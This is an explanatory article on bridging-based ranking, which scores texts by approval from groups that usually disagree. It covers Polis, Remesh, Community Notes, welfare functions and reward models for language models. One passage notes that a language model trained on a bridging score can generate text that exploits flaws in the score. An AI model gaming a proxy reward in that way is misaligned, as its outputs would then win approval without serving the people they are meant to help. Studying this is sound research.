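# Bridging objectives: rewarding AI outputs that opposing groups both approve

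## Approval from groups that usually disagree

A bridging objective is a rule that scores a text by how well people receive it across groups that usually disagree, rather than by how many people like it in total. Deliberation platforms rank participants' statements by such scores. The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses one to decide which Community Notes (short user-written corrections and additions) appear under posts. Researchers have also used or proposed bridging scores to select language models' outputs and train the models.

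The basic quantity is the approval rate, the share of a group's members who approve a text. A bridging score is any number that rises when people who otherwise disagree both approve a text, and bridging-based ranking orders content by that score.

Most large platforms rank content by engagement. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, describes the usual procedure: the system predicts which items will lead a user to click, comment or stay longer, and puts those items at the top. Platforms mix many signals and define engagement in different ways. In 2012, for instance, YouTube switched from maximising video views to maximising watch time, which encouraged people to make longer videos. Ovadya worries most about how such a system affects what people produce. Attention brings money, power and status, so politicians and journalists have a reason to make whatever the ranking favours. The ranking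 tends to favour divisive material because people readily attend to threats and outrage. He concedes that outside researchers have little access to platform data and disagree about how far recommendation systems cause division.

Ovadya illustrates bridging-based ranking with a toy example. A social network has a green party and a blue party, and the system must order four posts for a green user. Engagement-based ranking puts the posts that other greens liked at the top, regardless of what blues thought of them. Bridging-based ranking starts with the only post that members of both parties liked and puts the most divisive post last.

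Ranking by total approval avoids one problem with ranking by engagement, because angry clicks no longer help a post. But a total doesn't show who approves. If 90 of 100 raters belong to one camp, a text can reach 90 per cent approval without any from the other. Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, began with a rule of this type, which required 84 per cent of a note's ratings to be "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that outside researchers found coordinated raters could exploit such a rule. The percentage also depended partly on who chose to rate a note, and raters were not a random sample. Followers of a post's author were more likely than other users to rate the notes on it, and some studies suggest that contributors preferred to rate content from the opposing political side.

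An approval rate of 84 per cent is more informative when it holds in every group than when it holds only for all participants combined. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 dialogue among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which produced joint statements supported by at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side. The organisers had expected the sides to send unequal numbers, and an overall percentage would have given the larger side more influence over the result.

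### From YourView to Community Notes

Konya and colleagues date the first implementation of bridging-based ranking to 2012, on YourView, an Australian policy forum. Van Gelder (2012) explains in *Cultivating Deliberation for Democracy* that the forum listed major public issues, such as a carbon tax or gay marriage, with the main arguments on either side, and participants voted and added comments. A simple count of their votes gave the "raw vote". The software also computed a considered collective view, in which each vote counted in proportion to the voter's "credibility", a score based on their whole record on the site.

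Accounts of that score differ in emphasis. Van Gelder bases it on "epistemic virtues", habits that help a person acquire knowledge, such as open-mindedness, cogency and willingness to change one's mind. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, write that credibility mainly measured how much support a participant's comments on an issue drew from people who disagreed with that participant about it. Under this definition, respect from credible opponents could also make a person more credible, much as Google's PageRank algorithm gives more weight to links from pages that themselves attract links. If Ovadya and Thorburn are right, YourView was already rewarding approval from opponents, although it rewarded people, whereas later systems reward texts. The project ran from about 2011 to 2014, and van Gelder (2016) considers its use in Fairfax Media's coverage of the 2013 federal election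 its high point.

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, is closer to what the term now means. Participants submit short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on the comments of others. The software sorts people with similar votes into two to five groups and highlights the comments supported in all of them. The groups are based only on votes in that conversation, so nobody has to declare a party. Taiwan has used Polis to inform its digital policy, and Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) report in *Polis* that its consultations have discouraged trolling and directly affected legislation. The platform's bridging score, group-aware consensus, multiplies the groups' approval rates. Remesh, a dialogue platform that the United Nations has used for peacebuilding since 2020, has hosted dialogues that rank statements by max-min agreement, the lowest approval rate in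 any group.

Twitter started the Birdwatch pilot in the United States on 25 January 2021. It later replaced its 84 per cent supermajority rule with a statistical model that infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and credits a note only for the helpfulness that viewpoints do not explain. The model places raters along a continuous scale, so it does not need to divide them into groups. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users and found that notes selected by the model seemed more helpful to people of different political affiliations than notes selected by the supermajority rule.

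The term "bridging-based ranking" came after the first systems. Ovadya's report of May 2022 presented it as a general programme for platforms, with Birdwatch, Polis and Remesh as early examples. Ovadya also argued against two more familiar reforms, writing that a chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and that letting users choose their own ranking system gives them more control but does little to change the incentives of the people who write for them.

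### The goal and the proxy

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) define the goal of bridging as an "increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides", so that people have room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They call a system bridging to the extent that its choices about what to show people cause this increase. They do not want to end conflict or move everyone to the political centre.

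A platform can hardly measure how each post affects trust between groups, so its designers choose a proxy that a computer can calculate. The usual proxy, as Konya and colleagues note, is diverse approval, which means that people who would normally disagree with each other all approve the item. Approval can mean as little as a favourable reaction, so a conservative who finds a progressive's post fair and well put counts as approving it even if they reject its conclusion.

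Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval a particularly promising proxy but say that the evidence for its validity is limited. They have reason to be careful, because another plausible proxy, exposure diversity, has fared badly. Exposure diversity means showing people material from sources they do not normally see, and some research suggests that indiscriminate exposure to the other side makes relations worse. Diverse approval can also miss the goal. A puppy video pleases both sides but does not change political debate. Worse, voters on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, and a text that flatters the prejudice would then score well with both.

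Better measurement would not remove the difficulty entirely. Ovadya and Thorburn cite a study in which one intervention reduced hostility between partisans but also increased support for partisan violence. Whether it counts as bridging depends on which survey question one trusts. They recommend using a broad set of measures, all judged against the informal goal. A high bridging score is therefore direct evidence of approval across groups, but only indirect evidence of understanding or trust.

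The gap between goal and proxy matters more the harder a system optimizes for the proxy. A ranking system chooses among existing texts, although people may learn over time to write what it favors. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that a bridging signal can also be part of a machine-learning system's reward function, and that their ideas extend to systems that generate content. A language model trained on a bridging score can produce new text that scores well, including text that exploits flaws in the score.

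### Training on human ratings

Developers of language models usually begin by training a model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and then adjust its behaviour with human judgements. In a common version of this second stage, raters compare two answers to the same prompt or grade answers one at a time. The developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a model that predicts how people would rate a text. They then train the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest. A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answer but no information about the rater. When raters disagree, it meets the same text with conflicting labels, and the prediction that minimises its error lies in between: for approve-or-reject judgements, it is the overall share of raters who approve. Suppose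 that 70 per cent of the raters come from one group and 30 per cent from another. An answer that the whole larger group approves and the whole smaller group rejects then has an expected rating of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. An answer that 70 per cent of each group approve has exactly the same expected rating, and training on the reward model favours neither. (With pairwise comparisons the result is not a simple mean of approval, but it still comes from pooled judgements that carry no record of who disagreed with whom.)

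### Utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare

Averaging is one way to combine the approval of several groups. The bridging systems above use other methods, some with little theory behind them. *Community by Design* (2025), for example, describes the Polis score as "largely ad hoc", though aimed at a crucial goal. Welfare economics offers a more systematic way to compare the options. A social welfare function combines the utilities of several people or groups into one number to be maximised. To apply it to texts, one can treat a group's approval rate as its utility. This is a simplification, since an approval rate measures how many people approve, but not how strongly they feel.

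Take two groups, A and B. Let *p* be the approval rate in group A, *q* the approval rate in group B, and *w* the share of all people who belong to A.

Utilitarian welfare is the average utility, weighted by group size:

U = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *q*

A large enough gain in one group's approval can always offset a loss in the other's, at a rate that depends only on the groups' sizes. If group A contains 70 per cent of the people, a gain of one percentage point in A offsets a loss of two and a third points in group B.

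Nash welfare, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the utilities:

N = *p* × *q*

Some writers use the geometric mean, √(*p* × *q*), which ranks texts in the same order as the product and stays on the scale of an approval rate. Halving one group's approval rate halves the product, whether the rate falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.2 to 0.1. A text that nobody in one group approves scores zero, whatever the other group thinks.

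Maximin is the rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person or group, so a text's score is the lower of the two rates:

M = min(*p*, *q*)

Additional approval in the group that already likes the text more changes nothing here, however large the gain.

Only the utilitarian formula accounts for group size. In the Nash product and the minimum, as written, a group with 30 per cent of the people counts as much as a group with 70 per cent. If each rater were a unit instead of each group, with a utility of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, a single rejection would reduce both the Nash product and the minimum to zero, so almost every text on a contested subject would tie at zero.

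### Four answers to one question

We can compare the rules with an invented example. A user asks an AI assistant whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Group A, with 70 per cent of the raters, mostly favours the charge, and group B, with the other 30 per cent, mostly opposes it. The assistant has four candidate answers.

| Answer | Content | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B |
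|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Argues for the charge and dismisses the objections | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Compromise | Supports a charge with exemptions for people who have to drive | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Vague | Observes that traffic policy involves trade-offs and that residents differ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Minority-favoured | Argues against the charge and for better buses instead | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The two groups rank these four answers in opposite orders. No answer beats another in both groups, so any overall ranking depends on the rule that combines the rates.

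## Scores computed from group approval rates

Combining approval rates across groups requires first dividing participants into groups. On Remesh, the organisers specify the groups before anyone votes, while Polis computes them from the votes.

### Max-min agreement on Remesh

Participants in a Remesh dialogue answer demographic questions when they enter, and their answers determine which groups they belong to. They then write short replies to an open question and vote on other people's replies. Their votes give each reply its bridging score:

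max-min agreement of *s* = the minimum of *a*(*s*, *G*) over all groups *G*

Here *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. The groups can overlap. For example, a 60-year-old Republican woman belongs to the groups of older people, Republicans and women, and the approval rate in any of these groups can determine the score.

Nobody has time to vote on every reply, so a statistical model estimates the missing votes and the platform computes the approval rates from the completed table. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used the method three times with members of the US public to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each run involved at least 1,500 people, about 5,000 replies and nearly 100,000 votes. The organisers selected the replies with the highest max-min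 agreement, had GPT-4 turn them into draft clauses, and revised the draft with experts and a second set of participants. In the final votes, between 75 and 81 per cent of participants supported each set of guidelines. Across groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, the lowest support for each set was between 70 and 75 per cent.

The score depends heavily on the list of groups, because adding a group can lower the minimum but never raise it. Suppose that 80 per cent of each political party agree with a statement, but only 45 per cent of people under 25 do. The statement scores 0.45 even if the dispute has nothing to do with age. The 45 per cent may also come largely from estimated votes. In their later work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues worried that a long list of groups would exclude a statement that bridged the main divide because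 the model predicted low agreement in one subgroup. They therefore added a second selection of statements using the Community Notes method, which doesn't require a list of groups.

Researchers have also used max-min agreement to judge a whole shortlist. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) defines a shortlist's consensus as the highest max-min agreement across political groups achieved by any statement on it. One statement acceptable to every group is therefore enough to give the whole list a high score.

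### Group-aware consensus on Polis

Small and colleagues describe how Polis gets from the votes to the groups and then to a score for each comment.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. "Agree" counts as +1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Many cells are empty because participants see only some of the comments. The software fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that comment received. If 30 people agreed with a comment, 10 disagreed and 10 passed, everyone who never voted on it gets the value (30 − 10) / 50 = 0.4. The software excludes participants with fewer than seven votes from the analysis.

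In a conversation with 100 comments, each participant now has 100 numbers. Polis reduces these to two using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which participants differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation. These two directions give each participant a position on a flat map. People who cast few votes land near the centre because most of their numbers are averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each participant's distance from the centre by √(*C* / *C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of comments and *C*ₚ is the number that participant voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 comments ends up twice as far from the centre.

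The software then divides the map by k-means clustering, which places *k* centres, assigns every participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its participants, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Polis tries every number of clusters from two to five and keeps the one that best separates them, measured by how close participants are to their own cluster compared with the others. A new number must be best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, because otherwise the groups on participants' screens could keep changing early in a conversation.

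Finally, Polis computes a smoothed approval rate for each group:

smoothed approval rate = (1 + number of "agree" votes) / (2 + number of all votes)

Group-aware consensus is the product of these rates. Suppose 30 of 40 voters in one group and 6 of 8 in the other agree with a comment. Both raw rates are 0.75, but the smoothed rates are 31/42 ≈ 0.74 and 7/10 = 0.70, so the comment scores about 0.52. Smoothing pulls rates towards one half, most strongly where there are few votes, and a group with no votes on the comment counts as 0.5. The score also falls as the number of groups rises. A comment with a rate of 0.8 in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so scores are comparable only between comments in the same conversation.

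Small and colleagues illustrate the method with a 2015 Taiwanese consultation on Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, of whom 1,238 remained after moderation and the seven-vote rule, along with 98 comments. Polis found two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. The map's two directions captured 22 and 6.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, so the map left out more than two-thirds of it. Both groups supported fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. Responses depended a good deal on wording. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners" but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

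Choices made at each stage of the calculation affect the groups. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that k-means can put people in a cluster whose centre is far from their own position. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. He notes that the software forms between two and five groups whatever the participants think. It also starts each new clustering from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived, and an analyst cannot reproduce them from the published votes. Yet official reports and press accounts often present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Gelauff advises organisers to run their own analysis once a conversation has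 closed.

### Every comment as a dividing line

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026), object to any score that relies on a single division of people into groups, whether the organisers choose it or an algorithm finds it, because people can disagree along several lines at once. In a conversation about charging drivers to enter a city centre, Polis might divide participants into supporters and opponents of the charge. The same participants might also disagree about using cameras to record number plates, and each cluster might include people on both sides of that dispute. Group-aware consensus gives a comment no credit for winning over both sides of the camera dispute.

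Blair and colleagues found evidence of the problem while checking their own copy of the Polis calculation on a conversation with 371 comments. When they used the groups that Polis had exported, their scores matched the official ones almost exactly. When they instead clustered the same votes themselves, following the Polis method as closely as they could, the two rankings were still similar (rank correlation 0.93), but at least one comment's score changed by 0.565, more than half the length of the scale.

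Their alternative treats every comment as a dividing line. A comment *y* splits the participants into those who approve it and those who disapprove it. To score another comment *x*, one computes its approval rate on each side of this split, combines the two rates by some rule, and repeats the calculation for every comment in the conversation. The bridging score of *x* is the average of the results:

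B(*x*) = (1/*m*) × the sum of *b*(*a*₁, *a*₂; *w*) over all *m* comments *y*

Here *a*₁ is the approval rate of *x* among people who approve of *y*, *a*₂ is its approval rate among people who disapprove of *y*, and *w* is the share of all participants who approve of *y*. The rule *b* can be the minimum from Remesh, the product from Polis or something else.

Blair and colleagues give an example with six voters. Voters 1 to 4 approve comment *x*, and voters 1 and 5 approve comment *y*. Of the two voters who approve *y*, one approves *x*, a rate of 1/2. Of the four who disapprove *y*, three approve *x*, a rate of 3/4. The minimum of the two rates for this split is 1/2, and their product is 3/8. In a real conversation, the same calculation would be repeated for dozens or hundreds of other splits.

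This averaging may look like one option among many, but Blair and colleagues prove that it follows from three axioms:

- Election additivity: if the same people vote on two separate sets of comments, the score of *x* over both sets together is the average of its scores over each, weighted by the number of comments.
- Anonymity: exchanging the names of the voters changes nothing.
- Homogeneity: replacing every voter by the same number of identical copies changes nothing.

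A bridging score satisfies all three axioms (additivity, anonymity and homogeneity) if and only if it is an average over the splits that individual comments create between people who approve them and people who don't. In the proof, applying additivity repeatedly breaks the score of *x* into an average of scores, each computed against one comment *y*. Anonymity means each of these scores can depend only on how many people approve both comments, only *x*, only *y*, or neither. Homogeneity reduces these four counts to shares of the population, which contain the same information as *a*₁, *a*₂ and *w*.

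Anonymity and homogeneity are hard to object to, so the argument depends mainly on additivity. Additivity requires each comment to contribute to the score separately, which rules out finding groups from patterns across many comments, as Polis does. Someone who thinks the important groups are visible only in such patterns has a reason to reject it. Blair and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their method is not suited to distinguishing two hostile camps from a population in which people hold many different combinations of opinions.

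Averaging also weights every comment equally. If participants submit ten versions of a complaint about parking, the parking dispute counts ten times. Blair and colleagues expect contentious issues to attract more comments anyway, and rely on moderators to remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest that moderators or a language model could rate how substantial each comment is, so that platitudes count for less.

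### Equal rates or equal numbers

The averaging does not specify how to combine the two groups' approval rates within a split. The minimum and the product both reward approval from both groups, but they score an even spread of approval differently. Blair and colleagues show this with a comment that 60 people approve in a population of 100, split into groups of 70 and 30. The table gives their two main cases and three others for comparison.

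| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.86 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.71 and 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 42 | 18 | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 36 | 24 | 0.51 and 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.43 and 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The minimum is highest when both groups approve at the same rate, 0.6. With the total fixed at 60 approvers, raising one group's rate above 0.6 pushes the other's below it.

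For a fixed total number of approvers, the product of the two approval rates is highest when each group supplies half of them. With 60 approvers, 30 from each group, the rates are 3/7 and 1, and the comment scores 0.43, against 0.36 for equal rates. The product is (*n*₁ / 70) × (*n*₂ / 30), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of approvers in the two groups. The group sizes are fixed, so the score depends only on *n*₁ × *n*₂, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Here 30 × 30 = 900, while 42 × 18 = 756. If the smaller group has too few members to supply half the approvers, the product is highest when everyone in it approves. With 80 approvers, for example, the highest-scoring division is 50 and 30.

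Blair and colleagues call the idea behind the minimum "proportionality". A comment with a given number of approvers bridges most when each group supplies approvers in proportion to its size. They call the idea behind the product "connectivity". A comment bridges most when it creates the most connections, meaning pairs of approvers from different groups. The numbers 900 and 756 are counts of these connections.

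Proportionality suits someone who wants the groups equally satisfied with a text, while connectivity suits someone who wants as many pairs of people as possible to have found something in common across the divide, even if most of the larger group rejects the text. Two of the invented answers about charging drivers, the vague one and the minority-favoured one, show this contrast. Overall, 60 per cent of raters approve each answer. The vague answer has equal approval rates in the two groups and the higher minimum, while the minority-favoured answer has nearly equal numbers of approvers from each group and the higher product.

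*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores Polis comments by the lower of two groups' approval rates and finds that this score closely tracks the product of the rates. The choice between the two formulas may therefore seldom matter for actual comments, and how the software divides participants into groups may affect the ranking more.

### Pairwise disagreement

The product needs an adjustment before it can be averaged over many splits, because it can change even when the approvers are divided between the groups in the same way. Suppose again that a comment has 30 approvers in each of two groups. If the groups contain 70 and 30 people, all 40 disapprovers are in the larger group and the product is 3/7 × 1 ≈ 0.43. If the groups contain 50 people each, there are 20 disapprovers in each group and the product is 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.36.

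It isn't obvious that the first case deserves the higher score. One could argue that it does, because rejection from both sides is worse evidence for a bridge than rejection from one. But research on veto power in voting treats a large, like-minded group of dissatisfied people as a particular problem, which points the other way. Blair and colleagues leave the question open and require the score to ignore how the disapprovers are distributed. They propose this rule, which they call pairwise disagreement:

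*b* = 4*w*(1 − *w*) · *a*₁ · *a*₂

The term *w* × *a*₁ is the share of the whole population who belong to the first group and approve the comment, and (1 − *w*) × *a*₂ is the corresponding share for the second group. Their product is the number of connections divided by the square of the population. The factor 4 makes the highest possible score 1, when the two groups are equal in size and everyone approves. With 30 approvers in each group, the score is 4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.36, whether the groups contain 70 and 30 people or 50 and 50. When the group sizes are fixed, the rule ranks comments in the same order as the Polis product.

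The name comes from a second way to calculate the same score, which doesn't use groups. The disagreement between two people is the share of comments on which their votes differ. The score of a comment *x* is the sum of the disagreements between every pair of people who approve it. This sum is large when many people approve *x* and those people disagree on many other comments, which is close to the informal meaning of bridging.

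The two calculations agree because they count the same pairs of people in a different order. For any comment *y*, the number of pairs of *x*'s approvers who differ on *y* is the number who approve *y* times the number who disapprove it. This is also the number of connections that *x* creates across the split on *y*. Adding up these pairs comment by comment gives the average over splits, and adding them up person by person gives the summed disagreement.

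In the example with six voters, voters 1 to 4 approve *x*, and of these only voter 1 approves *y*. Three pairs therefore differ on *y*: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4. Dividing by 6² and multiplying by 4 gives 3/36 × 4 = 1/3. The formula gives the same result, since 4 × 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/3. (Blair and colleagues leave out the constant when they state the equivalence, but multiplying every score by the same number does not change the ranking.)

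The second calculation also shows how much the score depends on popularity. The number of pairs of approvers grows roughly with the square of their number, so pairwise disagreement is proportional to the average disagreement among a comment's approvers multiplied by the square of its overall approval rate. A comment with twice the approval rate of another scores higher unless the other's approvers disagree with each other at least four times as much on average. Blair and colleagues define a variant that divides the score by the approval rate, which gives popularity less weight.

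### Tests on elections and Polis votes

Blair and colleagues compared three scores on real votes: pairwise disagreement, a score from a family of means they propose for proportionality, and group-aware consensus. In the main tests, the second score was the minimum, averaged over all splits. For group-aware consensus, they formed the groups with their own version of the Polis clustering.

The first data came from two surveys of French presidential elections, chosen because each voter had marked every candidate as approved or not. The 2002 survey covers 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 survey covers 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Candidates take the place of comments, so a bridging candidate is one approved by voters who disagree about the other candidates.

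In 2002 the Socialist Lionel Jospin, with an approval rate of 40 per cent, ranked first under pairwise disagreement. Jean-Pierre Chevènement ranked first under both the averaged minimum and the Polis score. His approval rate was 30 per cent, but his supporters disagreed more about the other candidates. Because pairwise disagreement squares the approval rate, Chevènement could have overtaken Jospin only if his supporters had disagreed with each other about 1.8 times as much as Jospin's did, and the differences in disagreement between candidates' supporters were far smaller than that. Neither choice is plainly wrong, because no candidate had both higher approval and more varied supporters than either man.

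The scores differed more sharply in 2007. Pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum both ranked the centrist François Bayrou first, with 47 per cent approval. The Polis score ranked him 11th of 12 and Arlette Laguiller first, although Bayrou had a higher approval rate and more varied supporters. Blair and colleagues attribute his low score to the clusters the algorithm found. The product of the clusters' approval rates is small if even one cluster largely rejects a candidate, so different cluster boundaries could have given a very different ranking.

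This result is limited evidence against Polis in ordinary use. Small and colleagues write that their method needs at least tens of comments, and an election with 12 candidates offers few votes from which to infer a person's position. The three scores also agreed closely on three smaller sets of complete ballots, two from a poster competition in San Sebastián and one from a Czech university's choice of tutorials. But in one of the poster contests, the entry ranked first by the Polis score had lower approval and less varied approvers than the winner under the other two scores.

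Blair and colleagues then hid part of the French data to test how closely each score's ranking would match its ranking on the complete votes. They kept between 5 and 95 per cent of the votes, with 20 trials at each level, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. When votes were removed at random, the rankings by pairwise disagreement and the averaged minimum stayed close to the originals, while the Polis ranking matched its original noticeably less well once fewer than half the votes remained.

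The gap widened when they imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show. At low levels of observation, tau for the Polis score became negative in both elections, so the ranking from partial votes tended to reverse the ranking from complete ones. This is probably because every Polis score depends on the same clustering step, so errors in the groups affect all the comments together. Sparse votes are normal on Polis. In PrefLib, a public library of voting data, the median Polis conversation contains only 15.5 per cent of the possible votes. On the three smaller sets of ballots, the Polis score was more stable, but still less stable overall than the other scores.

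Each method was compared only with its own result on full data, so the comparison shows how stable the scores are when votes are missing, not whether they are correct. It may also be somewhat unfair to Polis, since Blair and colleagues clustered the final votes once instead of updating the groups as votes came in. They prove that, for their own scores, the number of participants needed for a reliable estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of comments. But the proof assumes that whether someone votes on a comment does not depend on who they are, and the number of participants it guarantees to be enough may be more than current platforms have.

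The last test used a real Polis conversation about Seattle's 15-dollar minimum wage, with 339 voters, 54 comments and 15.7 per cent of the possible votes. Each score put a different comment first:

| Score | Content of the top comment | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged minimum | No business should pay less than a livable wage, and others should not subsidise businesses that do | 63% |
| Group-aware consensus | Customers will have to pay more, and may start spending less and going out less | 59% |
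| Pairwise disagreement | Something must be done about income inequality, and this is a good if imperfect start | 72% |

The comment chosen by the averaged minimum had higher approval and more varied approvers than the one chosen by group-aware consensus. The comment chosen by pairwise disagreement had the highest approval of the three, as that score's emphasis on approval would suggest. Blair and colleagues only describe the case, since nobody knows how the participants would have voted on the comments they did not see.

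They also did not ask participants which comment best expressed common ground. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that asked a nationally representative sample a related question. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm, which is based on voting theory, than by one from Polis.

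## How Community Notes infers viewpoints and agreement

X tells users that a note appears publicly once enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful. Contributors are never asked for their viewpoints, so the basic Community Notes model estimates these jointly with each note's bridging score, using only the ratings and without comparing groups.

The technique, matrix factorisation, comes from recommender systems, which use it to predict, for example, which films a customer will enjoy. Recommenders use the estimated positions to match items to each person's taste. Community Notes estimates the same quantities but discards the part specific to each person and keeps a single score per note for everybody.

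### Positions from ratings

Contributors, and more recently AI note writers, propose notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The software records these ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note.

Nearly all of the table is empty. After 45 weeks, the Birdwatch pilot had 15,368 notes and 7,544 raters but only about 160,000 ratings, enough to fill about one cell in 700. The median note had four ratings. Wojcik and colleagues therefore dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, which left 7,088 notes and 3,261 raters. Polis fills empty cells with averages before analyzing the table for patterns, whereas the Community Notes model is fitted only to the ratings that people gave.

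For a rater *u* and a note *n*, the model predicts this rating:

r̂ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- μ, the global intercept, reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ, the rater intercept, is this rater's leniency compared with other raters.
- *i*ₙ, the note intercept, is the part of the note's estimated helpfulness that raters' viewpoints and leniency do not explain.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoint factors, numbers that place the rater and the note on a line with zero in the middle.

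The product of the rater's factor and the note's factor raises the predicted rating when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. If a note's factor is near zero, its predicted rating is about the same for every rater, apart from differences in leniency.

A small invented table shows how positions can emerge from ratings alone:

| | Note A | Note B | Note C | Note D | Note E |
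|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rater 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose μ is 0.5 and every rater intercept is zero. Raters 1 and 2 and notes A and B have a factor of +0.7, while raters 3 and 4 and notes C and D have a factor of −0.7. Note E has a factor of zero and an intercept of 0.5. These numbers reproduce the table almost perfectly. For rater 1, the predicted rating is 0.5 + 0.49 = 0.99 for note A, 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01 for note C and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for note E. Only note E needs an intercept, because both pairs of raters liked it and the factors account for who liked the other notes.

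Nothing in this calculation refers to politics. Reversing the sign of every factor leaves every product unchanged, so a positive sign has no meaning until someone checks who has it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), cited in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), compared the platform's factor with outside measures of ideology in 13 countries and found that it lined up with the left-right divide.

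### Fitting the model

Real tables are too sparse to determine all these numbers, and many different sets of values would fit the ratings about equally well. Wojcik and colleagues choose the values that make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = Σ (*r* − r̂)² + λᵢ × (*i*ᵤ² + *i*ₙ² + μ²) + λ_f × (*f*ᵤ² + *f*ₙ²)

The first term adds up the squared differences between actual and predicted ratings. The other two are penalties that grow as the estimates for each rater and note move away from zero. This is called regularisation, and it stops the model from drawing strong conclusions from a handful of ratings. In the reconstruction by Andreou and Sirivianos, which follows X's published code, the penalty on each note doesn't depend on how many ratings the note has, while the squared errors add up with every new rating. The estimates for a note with few ratings therefore stay closer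 to zero.

Wojcik and colleagues set λᵢ, the penalty on intercepts, at 0.15 and λ_f, the penalty on factors, at 0.03. Andreou and Sirivianos used the same values in 2026. The model penalises an intercept five times as heavily as a factor of the same size, so it explains ratings by viewpoint as far as it can before it credits a note with general helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues wanted this caution because they thought showing a bad note would harm the programme more than missing a good one.

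The software finds the best values by gradient descent, since the rater and note factors depend on each other and no formula gives the values directly. It starts from rough values, computes every prediction, shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats. Andreou and Sirivianos started with all rater and note intercepts at zero, μ at 0.5 and the factors at small random values. (The factors cannot all start at zero. Changing a rater's factor has no effect on a prediction while the note's factor is zero, and vice versa, so the factors would stay at zero and the software would infer no viewpoints.) They made 300 passes over 212.9 million ratings, which took about three hours on one graphics processor.

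A factor could be several numbers instead of one, which would place people on a map instead of a line. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second number, but it reduced the typical error on ratings not used to fit the model only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one number because more made the results harder to interpret and reproduce, but they expected to add more as the pool of contributors grew.

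### Support from one side

An invented example, much simpler than the real model, shows the effect of the unequal penalties. Every rater's factor is fixed at +1 or −1, μ and the rater intercepts are zero, and the only unknowns are a single note's intercept *i* and factor *f*. The predicted rating is *i* + *f* for raters at +1 and *i* − *f* for raters at −1.

Many raters on the plus side call the note helpful, and nobody on the minus side rates it. To fit these ratings, *i* + *f* only has to be close to 1. An intercept of 1 and a factor of 0 would do, which describes a note that everyone likes. So would an intercept of 0 and a factor of 1, which describes a note that pleases one side and annoys the other. The ratings cannot distinguish between the two descriptions, so the penalties decide. The first description costs 0.15 and the second costs 0.03. A mixture is cheaper still, because squaring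 makes one large number more expensive than two smaller ones. The cheapest mixture is the point where moving a little from the intercept to the factor, or back, no longer saves anything. There λᵢ × *i* = λ_f × *f*, and since *i* + *f* is about 1,

*i* = λ_f / (λᵢ + λ_f) = 0.03 / 0.18 = 1/6

The intercept accounts for one sixth of the approval and the factor accounts for the other five sixths. This split is the same whether 50 or 5,000 raters from the same side approve. If the two penalties were equal, the intercept would account for half.

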